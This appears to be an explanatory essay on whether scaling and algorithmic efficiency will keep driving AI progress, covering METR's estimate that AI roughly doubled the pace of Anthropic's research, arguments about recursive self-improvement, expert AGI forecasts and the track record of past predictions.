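Better algorithms let a developer reach the same loss with less computing power. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8-fold each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

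Halving the avoidable part of the loss takes about a hundred times as much computing power. If computing power for training grew 3.3-fold a year, developers would need nearly four years to do this. If efficiency also improved 2.8-fold a year, they would need about two years. If computing power stopped growing and only efficiency improved, they would need about four and a half.

That last calculation is probably too hopeful. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the efficiency gains by removing individual improvements from small models and measuring the loss. The improvements they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, whereas Ho's estimate implied a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Most of the remainder came from the change to transformers, whose advantage over older networks grows with computing power, so small models improved much less than large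 ones. If Gundlach is right, part of what people call algorithmic progress depends on scaling and would slow if scaling did.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who formerly led Cohere's research lab, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in her essay "On the Slow Death of Scaling" (2025). She argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast, and that the field has neglected other ways to improve models. Small recent models often beat much larger older ones. In one of her examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperformed the 180-billion-parameter Falcon, which had been released less than a year earlier.

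The gap in this example is smaller when measured in computing power. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters as the small Llama, but training it took only about five times as much computing power, because Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. Meta partly made up for Llama's smaller size with more text, which is the input most likely to run short. Hooker is right that size is a poor guide to ability, but the example doesn't show that a developer with better methods would gain nothing from more computing power.

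Choosing better training text also helps. The developers of Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, removed duplicates and selected text by quality. Stanford HAI calls its results on several tests comparable to those of Grok 4, which has an estimated 3 trillion. On the 2025 AIME, however, an Olmo 3 model scored 78.1% and Grok 4 scored 92.7%, so the smaller model made about three times as many mistakes.

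### Models that help to build models

If algorithms can make up for scarce inputs, the supply of good research matters as much as the supply of chips. Anthropic has published an index of how much of its own model research Claude leads. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. "Leads" overstates Claude's role, since people still set the tasks and supervise the work.

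Leading a quarter of the work need not make progress a quarter faster. To find out how much faster it had become, METR's staff spent eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The estimates vary a good deal with the method:

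| Measure | Compared with before |
|---|---:|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |
| Growth in Anthropic's own capability index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Staff's own estimate of their productivity with AI | about 12 times |

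The second to fourth rows come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which summarizes the assessment. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

The last row measures something else and is weak evidence even of that. It comes from informal polls and interviews, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* People judge their own productivity badly. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and criticised the staff survey's small sample and question framing.

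Still, a twelvefold gain in some tasks could fit with a twofold gain overall. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of s and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes faster by:

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

With s at 12, the overall speed doubles when f is about 55%. Even if that 55% took no time, research would be only 2.2 times as fast, because people would still do the other 45% at the old speed. For research to become much faster, models would have to take over more kinds of work, such as choosing which experiments to run. METR found that models could not yet make the most important contributions to training on their own, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

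METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details would help other companies go faster too.

Anthropic's public account was more cautious than its private one. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called a speedup of more than twofold plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July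 models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Would the feedback sustain itself?

A better model can speed up research, which produces a still better model. People who expect an intelligence explosion, or rapid recursive self-improvement, think each round of this process could be faster than the last. Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

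As a simplified example of what such a number means, suppose researchers make a model 10% better, and the better model helps them improve it by a further 1% to 2%. That improvement leads to a still smaller one, and so on. Together, the improvements add up to between 11% and 12.5%, so the feedback is useful but dies away. For it to keep going without outside help, each 10% improvement would have to produce at least another 10%.

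Naam thinks the feedback is weak because progress gets harder over time. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and companies have needed exponentially more resources to keep the same pace. If he is right, researchers might need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He published this in September, before METR's assessment, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

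Research can become faster without continuing to accelerate, so METR's twofold speed-up doesn't refute Naam. But if AI caused most of the speed-up, his position is harder to defend, because METR also saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration. In a later post, Naam replies that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. This need not contradict METR on training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

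thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the same assessment as a warning that fully automated self-improvement could be less than a year away. He calls this a naive extrapolation, and it is a long one, since it starts from about a year of results at a single company. But sceptics had to revise their views as well. He reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who follows the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

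The share of research that models can do is the most important unknown here. Naam's estimate describes the feedback at the current share. If models learned to choose good experiments, and not only run them, the feedback would strengthen. Nobody can reliably predict when that will happen.

### Two Stanford reports on the limits of scaling

Two reports from Stanford in 2026 seem to disagree about whether scaling is slowing down. AI100, a project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, published its third report in November. According to a summary by Smith (2026), *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the panel found that scaling drove the main advances since 2021 but is now meeting limits on data and computing power. The panel, which included Hooker, expects developers to rely more on inference compute, better algorithms and smaller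 models.

The AI Index, published in April, found no plateau in what models can do. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on computer tasks, the success rate rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3%, Lynch reports. Agents solved 93% of a set of cybersecurity problems, up from 15% in 2024. Robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks, such as folding clothes.

The reports are compatible, because AI100's warning is about the inputs to narrow scaling, while the AI Index measured results. Results can keep improving while one input gets scarce, if developers find another way to spend their money. Constantin's headline that scaling is "running out of road" is stronger than the panel's own summary. The panel also says that few people predicted where AI would be today, and that the next five years should surprise us just as much if the pace continues. It gives no date by which the constraints will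 stop progress.

### What experts expect

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those who answered, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Francesca Rossi, a past president of the association, gives a common reason in Brodsky's *Beyond big models*. She says models could solve olympiad problems but still failed at sums a schoolchild could do.

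The question didn't define "current approach". Someone who took it to mean larger pretrained models could answer "unlikely" and still expect reinforcement learning to succeed. The survey also had no question about dates, so a respondent could doubt scaling and still expect a new idea to produce AGI within ten years. The survey is good evidence that academics distrusted the simplest version of the scaling hypothesis in early 2025, and weaker evidence about anything since.

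Other surveys and forecasts do give dates. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts, and published the panel's updated answers on AGI in June 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the panel. Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast. The AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027, a detailed scenario of fast progress.

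| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 (April 2025) | An AI does everything the best programmers at an AI company do, faster and more cheaply | March 2027, in the scenario |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" (July 2026) | One system chats like a person, does well at school mathematics and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" (July 2026) | One system survives two hours of expert questioning, passes knowledge and programming tests, and assembles a complicated model car | October 2032 |
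| AI Impacts (2023) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute (spring 2026) | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts (2023) | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

These are all middle estimates except the scenario. Much of the spread comes from how each milestone is defined. A system could reach the first Metaculus milestone with a few impressive skills, but a single occupation that was hard to automate would delay the last two. The model car task also requires a robot, which may have little to do with reasoning.

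The wording of a question can change researchers' forecasts even when the definitions are nearly the same. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every occupation too. Yet the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the two events 69 years apart. Their middle estimate for all tasks also moved 13 years closer in one year, from 2060 in the previous survey to 2047. Estimates this sensitive to phrasing and recent news don't support much planning around a particular year.

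The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 assumes that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about half of 80%, or 40%. The institute's superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events, gave 2047 on the same assumption.

The dates in the table don't indicate whether scaling will produce AGI, because a forecaster who expects AGI in 2032 may be counting on an invention that nobody has made yet.

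### The record of past predictions

In March 2022 Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Google announced PaLM less than a month later, and GPT-4 followed within a year. The title was wrong as a prediction of what models would soon be able to do. Some of the essay's points have held up better, including its complaint that models invented facts and its call for hybrid systems.

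Many optimistic predictions about AI have not come true on time. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and few people would say that it was. In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but that September people still wrote far more than 10% of the world's new code.

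The AI 2027 forecast is not yet due, but Naam calculates that its original version overestimates, by more than a hundredfold, the length of real research tasks that models can do. By contrast, thezvi thinks METR's twofold speed-up puts progress several months ahead of the scenario. Both could be right, because Naam looks at the length of tasks that models can reliably finish inside OpenAI and Google, while thezvi looks at how fast research is moving at Anthropic.

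Forecasters who predicted test scores have mostly guessed too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7%, and it scored 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and Chinchilla scored 67.5%. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts gave an average chance of 8.6% that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

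These examples may not be representative, because people remember bold forecasts that failed better than dull ones that came true. But they fit what happened after 2022, when models kept passing tests sooner than forecasters expected and taking over whole jobs later than optimists expected. Rising test scores are a limited basis for predicting an early date for human-level reasoning, because they have been the easiest measure to improve. But models passed the last few tests quickly, so current models' failure on a particular test is not a strong reason to predict a late date either.
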